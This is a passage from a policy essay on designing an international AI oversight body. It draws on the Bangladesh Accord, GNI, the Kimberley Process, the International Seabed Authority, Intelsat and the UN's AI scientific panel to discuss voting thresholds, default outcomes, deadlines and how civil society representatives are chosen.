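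The Alliance paid workers faster than the Accord when a factory closed. It gave them up to two months' wages from a central fund, often within days, and left the employer to pay another two. The Accord promised more, four or six months' wages depending on the type of closure, but expected unions to negotiate the money from employers. Of eight factories that shut, one had paid its workers in full, three had paid two to three months' wages, and four cases were still open. Some unionists who had signed the Accord told Donaghey and Reinecke that they preferred the Alliance's speed.

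The complaints systems had a similar trade-off. Workers could call the Alliance's helpline anonymously, and callers reported locked exits and cracked columns, though only 21% of the issues they raised were about safety. The Accord's procedure was slower but could force a remedy. When a factory in Dhaka forced out nine workers after a complaint about overloaded floors, the Accord investigated for six months, then ordered the owner to reinstate them with back pay or lose the factory's Accord customers, and the owner complied. The owner of another factory, BEO Apparel, closed the business rather than rehire the union members he had fired. An AI body should offer both a confidential line for developers' staff and a formal complaints procedure that ends in a ruling.

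### Two brands in arbitration

The unions used their strongest power, arbitration, twice under the first Accord. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the two global federations filed a claim against one brand in July 2016 and against another in October. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time or to make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear both claims. It scheduled a hearing for March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

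One of the settlements was worth $2.3 million, among the largest sums a brand had paid to fix dangers in its supply chain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*. IndustriALL, one of the two federations, says the first settlement set aside substantial funds for repairs. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the parties confirmed that the brands had done what they promised.

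The claims took 17 and 15 months to settle, which is far too slow for an urgent danger but quick enough to make a company pay for repairs it has put off. Because both cases settled, the tribunal never ruled on what the Accord required of a brand. It also kept the brands' names secret, so anyone could read about a factory's faulty wiring but not learn which customer had allegedly failed to pay for its repair. Only two of more than 200 brands faced a claim. The threat of one may have persuaded others to pay, but nobody can measure how many.

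The Alliance offered no equivalent. Donaghey and Reinecke describe a Californian lawsuit in which workers tried to enforce Walmart's own code of conduct for suppliers. Walmart told the court that the code existed to protect its reputation, which left the workers without standing to sue. Outsiders may be just as unable to enforce an AI developer's published safety policy unless a contract or law gives them that right.

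### Why the comparison is weak evidence

Factories were not assigned to the schemes at random. The Accord's brands were mainly European and the Alliance's almost all North American, and the two groups may have bought from different kinds of supplier. Unions were rare in both schemes' factories but slightly more common in the Accord's. When a factory supplied brands from both schemes, each scheme recognised the other's inspections, so a repair counted as a success for both.

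Donaghey and Reinecke argue that the Alliance had to approach the Accord's standard to look credible, and that this explains the Alliance's labour committee and published reports. If so, the figures understate what binding power achieved, because the advisory scheme would have been weaker without the Accord. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on 69 interviews that ended in late 2015, three years before the Alliance closed.

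Other research does not fill the gap. Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman (2020), in *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?*, surveyed garment workers but could not separate the effects of the two schemes because of how they chose their sample. In *Binding Power*, the labour researcher Mark Anner (2018) credits the Accord's results to the real power it gave worker representatives and the duties it placed on brands. Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020), in *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh*, concluded that the Accord made substantial progress on safety compared with the Sustainability Compact, a set of promises between the Bangladeshi government and foreign governments. That comparison supports enforceable contracts over diplomatic promises, but it cannot isolate the effect of the unions' votes.

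Donaghey and Reinecke's strongest evidence for both schemes was that no major industrial accident had happened in a Bangladeshi garment factory since Rana Plaza. That record ended in July 2017, when a boiler explosion killed more than ten people at Multifabs, a factory that supplied Accord brands. The Accord had inspected the building, but its inspections did not cover boilers. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by testing a chatbot thoroughly and never examining the agent that its developer builds from the same model.

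### What became of the schemes

The Alliance closed in December 2018, and its members hired a local company to monitor their suppliers. The Accord continued under a new three-year contract, although the number of companies fell from 222 to 192, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the NGO witnesses. It then nearly lost access to the factories when a Bangladeshi court, in a case brought by a garment supplier, ordered it to stop work in the country. The order was lifted for a transition period only after the Accord agreed to hand its inspections to a national body.

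That body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over in June 2020. Garment manufacturers, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board, so the unions' share fell from half to a third and the owners of the inspected factories gained a vote. The brands are still bound by contract to the unions, first through the International Accord of 2021 and now through its 2023 successor, which runs for three years and renews automatically for three more. A similar programme has operated in Pakistan since 2023. In September 2026 the International Accord reported a record 300 signatory brands, buying from over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers.

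Companies first rejected a binding contract as too risky, but the binding scheme has since grown and the voluntary one no longer exists. The Accord's history also shows that a contract with a factory's customers cannot guarantee inspectors entry, because the host government can withdraw permission. A government that hosts an AI developer could do the same.

### Voting on the verdict at the Global Network Initiative

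Unlike the Accord, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) gives NGOs a vote on whether a company has passed its assessment. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded GNI in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its principles cover how technology companies should respond when governments demand users' data or the removal of content. Hickok and colleagues, whose article on AI summits GNI published, want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together instead of on separate tracks. GNI has long brought companies and civil society together in this way, but without governments.

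An independent assessor reviews each company's policies and a sample of the government demands the company has handled, then reports confidentially to GNI's board. The company chooses the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays for the review. The board then votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time.

Companies hold about half of the seats on GNI's board. Its supermajority rule requires two thirds of the board, including at least half of the members from each of its four groups, so more than half of the NGO members can block a finding by withholding their votes. GNI has revised its documents since 2008, so drafters should check the current charter for the rule's exact wording and the decisions the rule covers.

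The board reviewed three companies in the first round of assessments, five in the second and eleven in the third, and every one passed. Companies that volunteer for assessment are probably better than average, and "good faith" is a lenient test, but the board could also judge only what it was shown.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that had belonged to GNI since its launch, left over this problem in October 2013. Edward Snowden had revealed that summer how US intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies, and the law barred those companies from telling GNI about much of it. The EFF said it could not keep endorsing a process that hid such serious compromises from GNI's members, and doubted that even an independent audit would find them. In October 2016, three months after GNI published a favourable finding on Yahoo, Reuters reported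 that the company had secretly scanned all its customers' incoming emails for US intelligence in 2015.

An AI body will face the same problem with classified tests. Its assessors should list the kinds of evidence they could not see, and its board should be able to vote "unable to judge" as well as pass or fail.

### The same powers in an AI evaluation

| Source of power | Accord | GNI | AI evaluation |
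|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Inspectors enter factories on their own schedule | Assessors see company files, minus legally secret material | Evaluators test the model with and without safeguards, and read full test logs and incident records |
| Enforcement | Unions can seek an award that a court will enforce | The board can withhold a favourable finding | Civil society can take a breach to arbitration under a contract or licence |
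| Money | Brands pay by volume, and the committee hires the inspector | The company pays an assessor it has chosen | Developers pay a set fee to the body, which hires the evaluators |
| Publication | The inspector publishes within six weeks | The public sees a summary | Evaluators publish on a fixed date, leaving out details that would help attackers |

Access is harder to secure for a model than for a building, because a developer can submit one version for testing and sell another. Evaluators need a way to confirm that the two match, and the right to test again after an update. They also need incident records, because laboratory tests don't show what a model has already done in use. A standing duty to report incidents would spare regulators from having to request the records afterwards, as the European Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic.

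Enforcement depends on who signs the agreement. The Accord bound the brands that bought from the factories, and together they bought enough to make a threat to leave credible. Businesses and governments that buy AI, and cloud companies that host it, could likewise promise to drop any developer that refuses inspection or ignores the findings. Their threat would be weaker, though, because brands could choose among thousands of factories, while only a handful of companies make the most capable models. A law that makes inspection a condition of sale would be stronger, provided it also lets civil society groups bring a claim when the regulator fails to act.

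The charter should set the fee and the publication date so that neither a developer nor a majority of the board can use them as leverage over a particular report. Civil society should choose these four powers over a vote on each verdict if negotiators offer only one of the two. GNI's NGOs had such a vote and still could not have known about Yahoo's scanning, while the Accord's unions made two companies pay without voting on any inspection.

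## Settling what happens when a vote fails

A board may fail to agree on what to do about a model even after evaluators have tested it thoroughly. The charter's default outcome then determines what happens to the model. Every voting threshold has a default, whether or not the drafters thought about it. A divided board keeps the model off the market if its release needs approval, but leaves it on sale if the board has to vote to halt it.

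Suppose a board has 15 members and a motion needs two thirds, or ten votes, to pass. Six members want a model off the market, six want it sold, and three will support any motion. Either group of six can block a motion, because the other nine votes are not enough to pass it. If the model stays off the market until the board votes to release it, the cautious members can keep it off. If the model stays on sale until the board votes to halt it, the developer's allies can keep it on sale.

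Keeping a model off the market is not always the safer result. When the US government suspended Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it also took the model away from partners using it for cyber defence. A charter can set a default between full release and a ban, such as allowing only vetted customers to use a model until the board decides.

Defaults also affect the bargains members strike before any vote. In the earlier model, where a rule's strictness ran from 0 to 10, developers wanted 3, governments 6 and civil society 9, and every group had to agree. If failure means no rule at all (0), all three groups prefer any rule between 0 and 6 to failure. If failure means a ban (10), the only rules all three prefer to failure are those between 8 and 10, because civil society prefers a ban to any rule below 8. No bargain is possible under both defaults, even though the voting rule and the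 preferences are the same.

### Majority voting in 30 international organisations

Bodies that need everyone's consent probably fail to decide more often, and there is some evidence for this. Political scientists compared 30 international organisations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011. They counted how many decisions each organisation's main intergovernmental body, such as the Council of the EU or the UN Security Council, adopted each year.

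Raw totals would have been misleading, because the EU adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. The researchers therefore compared each organisation with its own past. One index set a year's output against the previous three years, and the other set it against the average of all earlier years. A score of 1 meant no change. They then tested whether output rose or fell with three features of an organisation's design:

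- majority voting, which takes away each state's veto
- delegation, which gives authority to an independent body such as a secretariat or court
- access for non-state actors, which ranges from a seat in the audience to, occasionally, a vote

Majority voting was associated with higher output in the long run. An organisation that moved from the bottom quarter of the sample to the top quarter on this feature could expect its long-term score to rise by 0.14. This effect is not very robust, because it stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant without an adjustment for events that hit every organisation in the same year.

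Delegation had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. A similar move up the scale was associated with a fall in the short-term score from 1.14 to 1.02. For the Whaling Commission in 1991, that would have meant four resolutions instead of six. The researchers suspect that states spend time and effort monitoring an independent body, which leaves less for reaching agreement.

Access for non-state actors made no consistent difference by itself, because its effect depended on the voting rule. Widening access from a low to a high level was associated with a fall of 0.17 in the long-term score where states relied most on consensus, and a rise of 0.24 where majority voting was strongest. The proposed explanation is that NGOs bring information and support, but a single state's veto can cancel both. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, opened up to non-state actors in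 1997 and its output fell. The trend reversed after it extended majority voting in 2000.

The study measures quantity, so ten trivial resolutions count for more than one good treaty. Organisations also choose when to change their rules, and states that already cooperate well may be readier to give up their vetoes. Because the access measure combines speaking rights with voting rights, which are rare, the study can't show what a civil society vote would do. It still gives drafters a reason to be wary of combining NGO access with a veto for every government.

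### Consensus on conflict diamonds

The Kimberley Process has that combination. Since 2003 its member governments have certified that shipments of rough diamonds are free of "conflict diamonds", which rebel movements sell to finance wars against legitimate governments. Governments make decisions by consensus. The diamond industry and a coalition of civil society groups take part as observers, with a prominent role in meetings and working groups but no power to block decisions.

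The definition doesn't cover violence by a government's own forces. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields, and human rights investigators estimated that soldiers had killed more than 200 people. NGOs wanted the scheme to treat diamonds from such violence as conflict diamonds, and the United States pressed for a broader definition when it chaired the process in 2012. Another attempt at reform ended without agreement in 2019. Each time, a few governments were able to block the change. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it and a handful of allies were likewise able to keep the war off the agenda.

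The consensus rule usually protects a country that is already trading, but it held back Zimbabwe's diamonds. In late 2009 the members put Marange exports under special supervision, which Zimbabwe accepted. Lifting the restrictions also required consensus, and for much of the next two years the members could not agree on the terms.

Civil society representatives walked out of the Kinshasa meeting in June 2011 after the chair announced that exports could resume despite several members' objections. The members approved exports that November. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to create the scheme, left the following month, and the Canadian group IMPACT left in 2017. Walking out was the strongest protest available to observers, who can't stop a consensus, and it embarrassed the scheme's members but didn't change the scheme's definition.

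The Kimberley Process did suspend the Central African Republic in 2013, after rebels overthrew the government. That case clearly fit its definition of conflict diamonds, and the country had no established government to defend it. In a consensus body overseeing AI, a small developer in a country without allies might face a similar suspension, while a company with a powerful home government would not.

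### Seabed mining plans that stand unless rejected

The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, has a default that strongly favours applicants. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 experts reviews each mining plan, and a Council of 36 states then decides on it.

Under the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, a Commission recommendation to approve a seabed mining plan stands unless two thirds of the Council members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of four chambers. If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Three of the chambers have four members each and represent, respectively, the main consumers of the metals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters. The fourth consists of the developing countries in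 the other 24 seats.

In a chamber of four, two votes against rejecting a plan prevent a majority, so the plan would go ahead even if the other 34 of the 36 states voted to reject it. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), which campaign for ocean conservation, also arrived at a figure of two. They also count abstentions, which fits poorly with the words "present and voting".

The default reverses if the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation. The Council can then approve the plan only by a two-thirds vote, and a majority of any chamber can block it, so three states could defeat a plan that the other 33 support. The Commission adopts its advice by simple majority, so in principle 21 experts and two states could get a plan approved against the wishes of 34 states. If two of those experts changed their minds, the plan would need the support of most of the Council.

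This rule had a sensible purpose. Pew's note quotes the negotiators' records from 1992, showing that they wanted to stop states from refusing access to an applicant whom the experts had found qualified under the ISA's regulations. The Council would write the regulations, the Commission would apply them, and the Council would confirm the result. But the ISA still has no regulations for commercial mining, so the Commission would have to invent its own criteria and could then bind the Council to them.

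That possibility became urgent in June 2021, when the Pacific island state of Nauru gave notice that it would sponsor a mining application. The notice gave the Council two years to finish the regulations, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–31 March 2023* (2023) explains. If it missed the deadline, it would have to "consider and provisionally approve" a pending plan without them. The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note* (2023) recorded broad agreement among states that this wording did not oblige the Council to approve a plan automatically. The Council missed the deadline of 9 July 2023.

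In March 2023 the Council said that the Commission need not recommend either approval or disapproval, which left the choice to the experts. Pew wanted the Council to instruct the Commission not to recommend approval until the regulations existed, which would have restored the ordinary voting rule. Brazil, France, Germany and others supported similar ideas. China, Norway and several other states worried that an instruction would damage the Commission's independence. Pew replied that the treaty makes the Commission a subordinate organ of the Council, which is correct, but allowing the experts only one recommendation would limit the advice they could give.

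Greenpeace International (2023) argued that a simple majority of the members present can extend the 60-day limit. If that reading is right, 19 states could postpone a mine that 34 states might be unable to reject, so the outcome can depend on whether a charter treats an extension as a matter of procedure or of substance.

Nobody has yet tested the rule on a commercial mine. In 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, the Canadian firm behind Nauru's planned application, applied for permits from the United States, which has not ratified the law of the sea convention. The permits would cover many of the same areas of seabed. The ISA opened an inquiry into whether the company's other subsidiaries were still meeting their obligations, and two of those subsidiaries took the ISA to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

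In July 2026 the Council nevertheless extended the exploration contract of one of those subsidiaries for five years, as the Commission had recommended. Under the treaty, extensions "shall be approved" when a contractor has tried in good faith to do the work but circumstances outside its control have prevented it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), Greenpeace questioned the company's good faith because data from the ISA contract had informed the American applications. France, Germany and other states insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause on seabed mining, but this gave them no extra power over a contract extension.

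The ISA has also been working on the regulations themselves since 2014 without finishing them. In Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), an observer from an ocean foundation ruled out adoption in 2026, and the Council next meets in March 2027. The law of the sea convention also requires a review of the seabed regime every five years, but members had completed only one in three decades, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025).

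An AI body that wants to give weight to its experts' advice can take two lessons from the International Seabed Authority (ISA). First, a recommendation to release a model should not bind the council until the council has adopted the standards that the experts are applying. Second, a default restrains only those who need the body's permission. As long as the ISA has no regulations, nobody can mine commercially under its authority, but a company with another government willing to license it has less reason to wait.

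### Intelsat's falling threshold

Intelsat, which set up the first global system of communications satellites, made it harder for a minority to block some decisions after 60 days. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note by the research group Forethought, summarises the arrangement. From 1964 to 1973, members held votes in proportion to their international telephone traffic and tried to decide unanimously. If they could not, 14 kinds of important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% of the total. For some of these, including the budget, contracts and satellite launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days.

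The negotiators chose such odd numbers because of the original shares. The United States had 61% of the votes, the European members 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together 8.5%. If every European member opposed a contract, the United States could get at most 8.5% from the other members, which was too little at first but exactly enough from the 61st day. The Europeans could therefore delay a satellite contract for two months but not block it on their own. The United States had a permanent veto because no important decision could pass without its votes.

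A delay like this gives some leverage over a side that is in a hurry, and it encourages both sides to talk. But the side that will win on day 61 has little reason to make concessions on day 50. The rule also favoured the member that wanted to go ahead. The United States could have built the system alone, and it accepted some limits on its control for the sake of an international organisation, so its partners could not ask for much more.

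An AI body could use the same device to make restrictions easier to pass over time. On a council of 20, a motion to take a model off the market might need 14 votes at first, 12 after two weeks and 11 after four. If each member voted by coin toss, the chance of passing would rise from 5.8% to 25% and then to 41%. A few governments could then delay a removal while a national company fixed its product, but they could not keep the product on sale indefinitely. Lowering the threshold for approving releases in the same way would help developers, who could wait until their opponents no longer had enough votes to block a release.

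### Why the Global Fund finds it easier to refuse

When the Global Fund's board decides without a meeting, its rules make it easier to refuse a grant than to approve one. Four objectors in either voting group can stop a grant, as they can most other motions. A motion to refuse a grant passes unless at least four members of each group object.

The three civil society members need only one ally to stop a grant, but they can't stop a refusal even if their whole group agrees with them. A refusal still passes when all ten implementers and three of the ten donors object, which is 13 of the 20 members.

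If each member independently had a 50% chance of objecting, a refusal would pass 31% of the time and a grant 2.95% of the time. The difference between the rules makes sense for a fund, because the board can approve a refused grant later but may not recover money wasted on a bad one.

The same reasoning applies when a developer wants to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. If the board refuses today, the developer can still release the weights next month, but nobody can recall them after release. A board could let a refusal stand unless four members of each chamber objected. The case for this rule is weaker when a model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it. A mistaken refusal also harms the patients and businesses that would have benefited, and a rule based only on the risks of release would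 ignore that harm.

### Fast enough for AI?

Any of these devices would have to keep pace with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, with 29 days between the last two. A 60-day procedure that started when GPT-5.1 came out would have ended a month after GPT-5.2's release.

| Device | Example | Time involved | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
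| Deadline with a default | Mining plans at the ISA | 60 days, which the Council can extend | No mining |
| Falling threshold | Intelsat | 60 days | The contract waits |
| Interim court order | Seabed mining companies against the ISA | Less than seven weeks | The inquiry goes on, with safeguards for the companies |
| Full court opinion | The right to strike at the ILO | 34 months | The dispute continues |
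| Emergency order | US order against Anthropic | Hours to impose, 18 days in force | The models are off the market |

A deadline of about 30 days looks realistic for a release decision, since the US government now wants to see new models roughly that long before release. It is harder to choose what should happen if the body has not decided by then. Automatic approval rewards developers who submit late or disorganized evidence, while automatic refusal rewards members who stall. Starting the 30 days only when the developer's file is complete deals with the first problem, as long as the body can request missing documents only once. Allowing a limited release to vetted users on day 31 would give both sides a reason not to delay.

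A chair's casting vote takes no time, but it only breaks ties. On a board of 20 that decides by simple majority, a tie occurs 17.6% of the time if members vote at random. Under a two-thirds rule, a motion with 10 or even 13 votes fails, so the chair has no tie to break. A chair who votes only in a tie has the same power as an ordinary member. A chair who also has an ordinary vote has about twice as much power, so the charter should not give both votes to a chair who comes from one of the constituencies. A neutral chair's casting vote suits questions that must be answered, such as which of two tests to use. It is a poor way to decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale, because the choice of chair would then matter more than most of the seats.

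Courts can take a long time to reach a final ruling, as the ILO found, but they can issue temporary orders quickly. The companies that challenged the ISA's inquiry filed no earlier than June 2026, and the tribunal issued interim orders on 18 July. The orders allowed the inquiry to continue but required the ISA to respect the companies' right to due process. They did not decide the merits, and six days later the Council reaffirmed the inquiry in the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026).

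An AI body would need a similar procedure that takes days, with judges or arbitrators appointed in advance. They could rule on whether the body had followed its charter and what should happen to the model until the case ended, but they would be badly placed to judge whether the model was safe. The charter should also let civil society members challenge a release on the same terms as a developer challenging a refusal. The seabed agreement sends disputes over rejected plans to the treaty's dispute procedures but has no matching clause for plans the Council approves, so states and conservation groups have a less certain route for challenging an approval they think is unlawful. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) published a legal opinion on the options open to states.

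Emergency orders are the only device in the table that works within hours, so their default deserves the most care. An order that lapses unless the members renew it prevents one official from banning a product indefinitely. But it lets the product's defenders win by staying away, because a meeting without a quorum can't renew anything. The FSC counters boycotts by holding a second ballot with no quorum requirement. That would work here if the second ballot followed within two days instead of two months and the order stayed in force until then.

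Members who would never vote for a permanent ban could also keep renewing a temporary one every week out of habit, leaving the developer under a ban that nobody had properly justified. After a fixed number of renewals, perhaps four, the body should have to hold a full vote on the evidence. If that vote fails, the model should return to the market under whatever conditions the evaluators recommend, because the members who want to restrict it will have had a month to make their case.

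## Choosing seat holders and keeping them independent

A voting rule gives civil society power only if its representatives can vote independently. If one of the Global Fund's three civil society members quietly depended on the opposing side and voted with it, the remaining two would need two allies instead of one to block a motion, even though the voting rule hadn't changed. An AI body therefore has to decide who chooses and pays its civil society members, and how to handle their conflicts of interest.

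### Representatives and experts

Civil society members hold seats because a constituency chose them to speak for it, and a good one is someone that constituency would choose again. Safety experts are chosen for their competence, so they should be judged on whether the evidence supports what they say.

Suppose evaluators estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help someone carry out a serious attack. An expert who thinks that number is wrong should say so and explain why. A patients' representative and a union representative can both accept the number, yet the first may vote to release the model and the second may vote against. Neither has made a mistake, because they are judging whether the risk is worth taking.

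Independence also means different things for constituency representatives and experts. A union representative can properly vote to protect members' jobs, and a constituency should be able to recall its representative over a single vote. Experts should not vote to protect an employer's product, and nobody should be able to remove them over an unwelcome finding.

Putting experts and civil society representatives in one group blurs their roles, as happened when the Global Partnership on AI had its civil society member speak for all the experts. The UN's Scientific Panel has a milder version of the problem. The UN's *FAQ* lists civil society among the panel members' backgrounds. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, and Sonia Livingstone, the children's rights scholar who signed the open letter to the ITU, probably notice harms that a computer scientist would miss. But they sit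 in a personal capacity, so a government that cites them as proof of civil society's participation would be overstating that participation.

Blurring the line between experts and campaigners hurts experts too. If a charter calls everyone an "independent member", a company can dismiss an expert's technical finding as a campaigner's opinion, and people can mistake a campaigner's view of acceptable risk for science.

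Mixing expert and representative roles sometimes helps. A body that only summarises evidence doesn't need to know whom each member represents, and a wider range of backgrounds makes it less likely to overlook a subject. Few civil society groups have technical staff, so a constituency may also want an engineer as its representative. That works as long as the engineer answers to the constituency and doesn't also hold an expert seat.

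*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about whole institutions. It proposes that the UN run a slow assessment with governments deeply involved, and that a separate body led by scientists report every year on advanced AI. Involving policymakers makes them more likely to accept the findings, but it takes time and can weaken the findings. A single board can get some of the same benefit at lower cost by having two kinds of seat, each with its own rules.

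### Four ways to fill a seat

| Method | Who controls entry | How an interested party could exploit it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by states | Governments | Get its own people into a national delegation | Government seats |
| Self-selection by a constituency | Member organisations | Fund or found friendly organisations | Civil society seats |
| Nomination with screening | The office that screens, then whoever approves the list | Influence the screeners | Expert seats |
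| Selection by lot | Whoever defines the pool | Fill the pool with friendly candidates | Citizens' panels, or a choice among equally qualified people |

Appointment by states may not be the method least open to companies, judging by the record of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards for two UN agencies. Only governments vote there, but each government chooses its own delegation. In *Cracking the Codex* (1993), Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang counted 2,578 participants in meetings between 1989 and 1991. About a quarter came from industry and 26 (1%) came from public interest groups. Nestlé alone sent more people than most countries.

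The count is more than thirty years old, was published by a campaign group, and measures attendance rather than influence. Still, some Codex votes have been very close. In 2012 the Commission approved residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67. If one government had switched sides, the vote would have been tied.

The voting rules in earlier sections would not prevent a developer from influencing a government's vote through its delegation, because they count a government seat as a government vote no matter who briefs the person holding it. An AI body should require delegations to publish their members' employers, and should bar a developer's staff from speaking or voting for a government on that developer's models.

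Industry-backed groups can also take NGO seats. The International Life Sciences Institute, founded in 1978 by a Coca-Cola executive and funded by food companies, took part in Codex meetings as a non-governmental observer. A charter that defines civil society only as "non-governmental" would also admit trade associations.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN panel is the main example in AI of nomination with screening. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. The ITU, the UN's digital technologies office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them after considering governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them in a single vote on 12 February 2026.

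The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate mainly objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, but also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen it (AP, 2026). That complaint is partly fair. The criteria were public, but officials still had to use a great deal of judgment to cut 2,600 people to 40 by expertise, discipline, region and gender.

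Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists him as a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39. An AI body should let any member challenge a candidate before the vote, on grounds listed in the charter, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest. A small neutral committee should decide challenges, since governments could otherwise use them to keep out their critics.

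Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, recalls that these countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and some say over how the panel runs. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence (Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). As a result, governments approve the list of experts but don't draw it up.

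The Assembly can still change the terms, and its 2027 review of the UN's digital agreements is an opportunity to do so. On 25 November 2026, one of its committees voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft on AI governance that Russia had introduced and that also deals with support for the panel. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Experts whose mandate depends on a divided assembly may be cautious even if they are formally independent.

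The limit of two members per nationality does less for geographical balance than it appears to. Members from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis and Senegal work at universities in Europe or North America. Only two members are American, but at least seven work in the United States. Members who work abroad may know their home countries very well, but a rule meant to bring in people who live with AI in poorer countries should consider where candidates work as well as their nationality.

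### A stricter test from Oxford

While states were negotiating the panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a different balance between rigour and legitimacy. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which would approve 15 to 20 experts proposed by the Secretary-General. Experts could not currently work for a government or company, or earn significant consulting income from one, but former employees would be eligible. Industry and civil society would advise the experts through separate councils.

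At least five of the UN panel's 40 members would fail that test. Four work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the fifth is Neznamov. The ban on government employees might exclude others, such as a research director at Australia's national science agency.

Much of the newest knowledge about AI is inside companies, which is a reason to keep company researchers on the panel. But employees usually can't share their employers' secrets, so the panel gains less from seating them than it might hope. It can hear from them as witnesses instead. Morse and colleagues would also allow up to three people with outside ties in each working group of 15 to 20. This seems sensible, since working groups gather evidence and don't approve the final report.

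The proposal is weaker in the powers it gives states and civil society over the text. The council of states could rewrite the experts' report by a two-thirds vote, or 27 of 40. The civil society council could only add a footnote, and only if all its members agreed, so one dissenting group could block a footnote that all the others wanted. The same rule in the industry council would let a large developer stop smaller firms from recording a complaint about it. A two-thirds rule for footnotes would suit both councils better.

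### The EU's Advisory Forum

The EU's Advisory Forum under the AI Act combines appointment and election. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications. They serve two-year terms, renewable once. According to the Commission, permanent seats go to the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three European standards organisations. The AI Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small firms and large ones.

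The members elected their own co-chairs in November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial side. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial side (European Commission), so that position did not go to one of the large developers.

The arrangement is a good one to copy, but each side should elect its own chair. If half the Forum's members were commercial and everyone voted for both chairs, the 87 commercial members would need only one vote from the other side to reach a majority of 88 and choose who speaks for civil society.

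The Commission is also choosing its own advisers. This conflict of interest is mild while the Forum's opinions are not binding, but it would be serious if the Forum could block the Commission. In that case, civil society organisations should choose their own members, with the Commission checking only that each organisation is eligible. The dispute over nominations at the EITI's 2016 conference shows how much a constituency can resent outsiders making the final decision.

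### Drawing lots

When a lottery makes the final choice, lobbying the selectors is pointless, but it still matters who controls the pool. Suppose a body draws ten members from a pool of 100, and ten people in the pool have ties to developers. The chance that four or more of them win seats, enough to block a motion that needs seven votes, is less than 1%. If developers then encourage 50 more people with ties to apply, 60 of the 150 have ties, and the chance rises to 62%.

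The body can cap each group's share of the lottery seats by dividing the pool by candidates' ties, region and occupation, then drawing a set number from each part. Even then, the winners aren't representatives, because they answer to no constituency. A lottery works better for choosing among equally qualified experts or for filling the citizens' assemblies that One Project proposes.

### Who is missing from the table

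The largest review of civil society's place in mixed bodies is *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 report by MSI Integrity, a research group that began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report followed about a decade of research on multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and civil society groups set standards together, sometimes with governments. It covered 40 international initiatives that set standards of conduct, and only five (13%) included people from affected populations on their governing bodies.

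The report concluded that these initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account for abuses, protecting the people affected or getting them a remedy. It argued that taking part also made NGOs less willing to confront companies. The group had started out hoping to improve such initiatives, which makes its change of mind more persuasive. But the report mostly covers voluntary schemes, so it doesn't show how civil society would fare in a body with legal power over companies. It also has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the initiatives.

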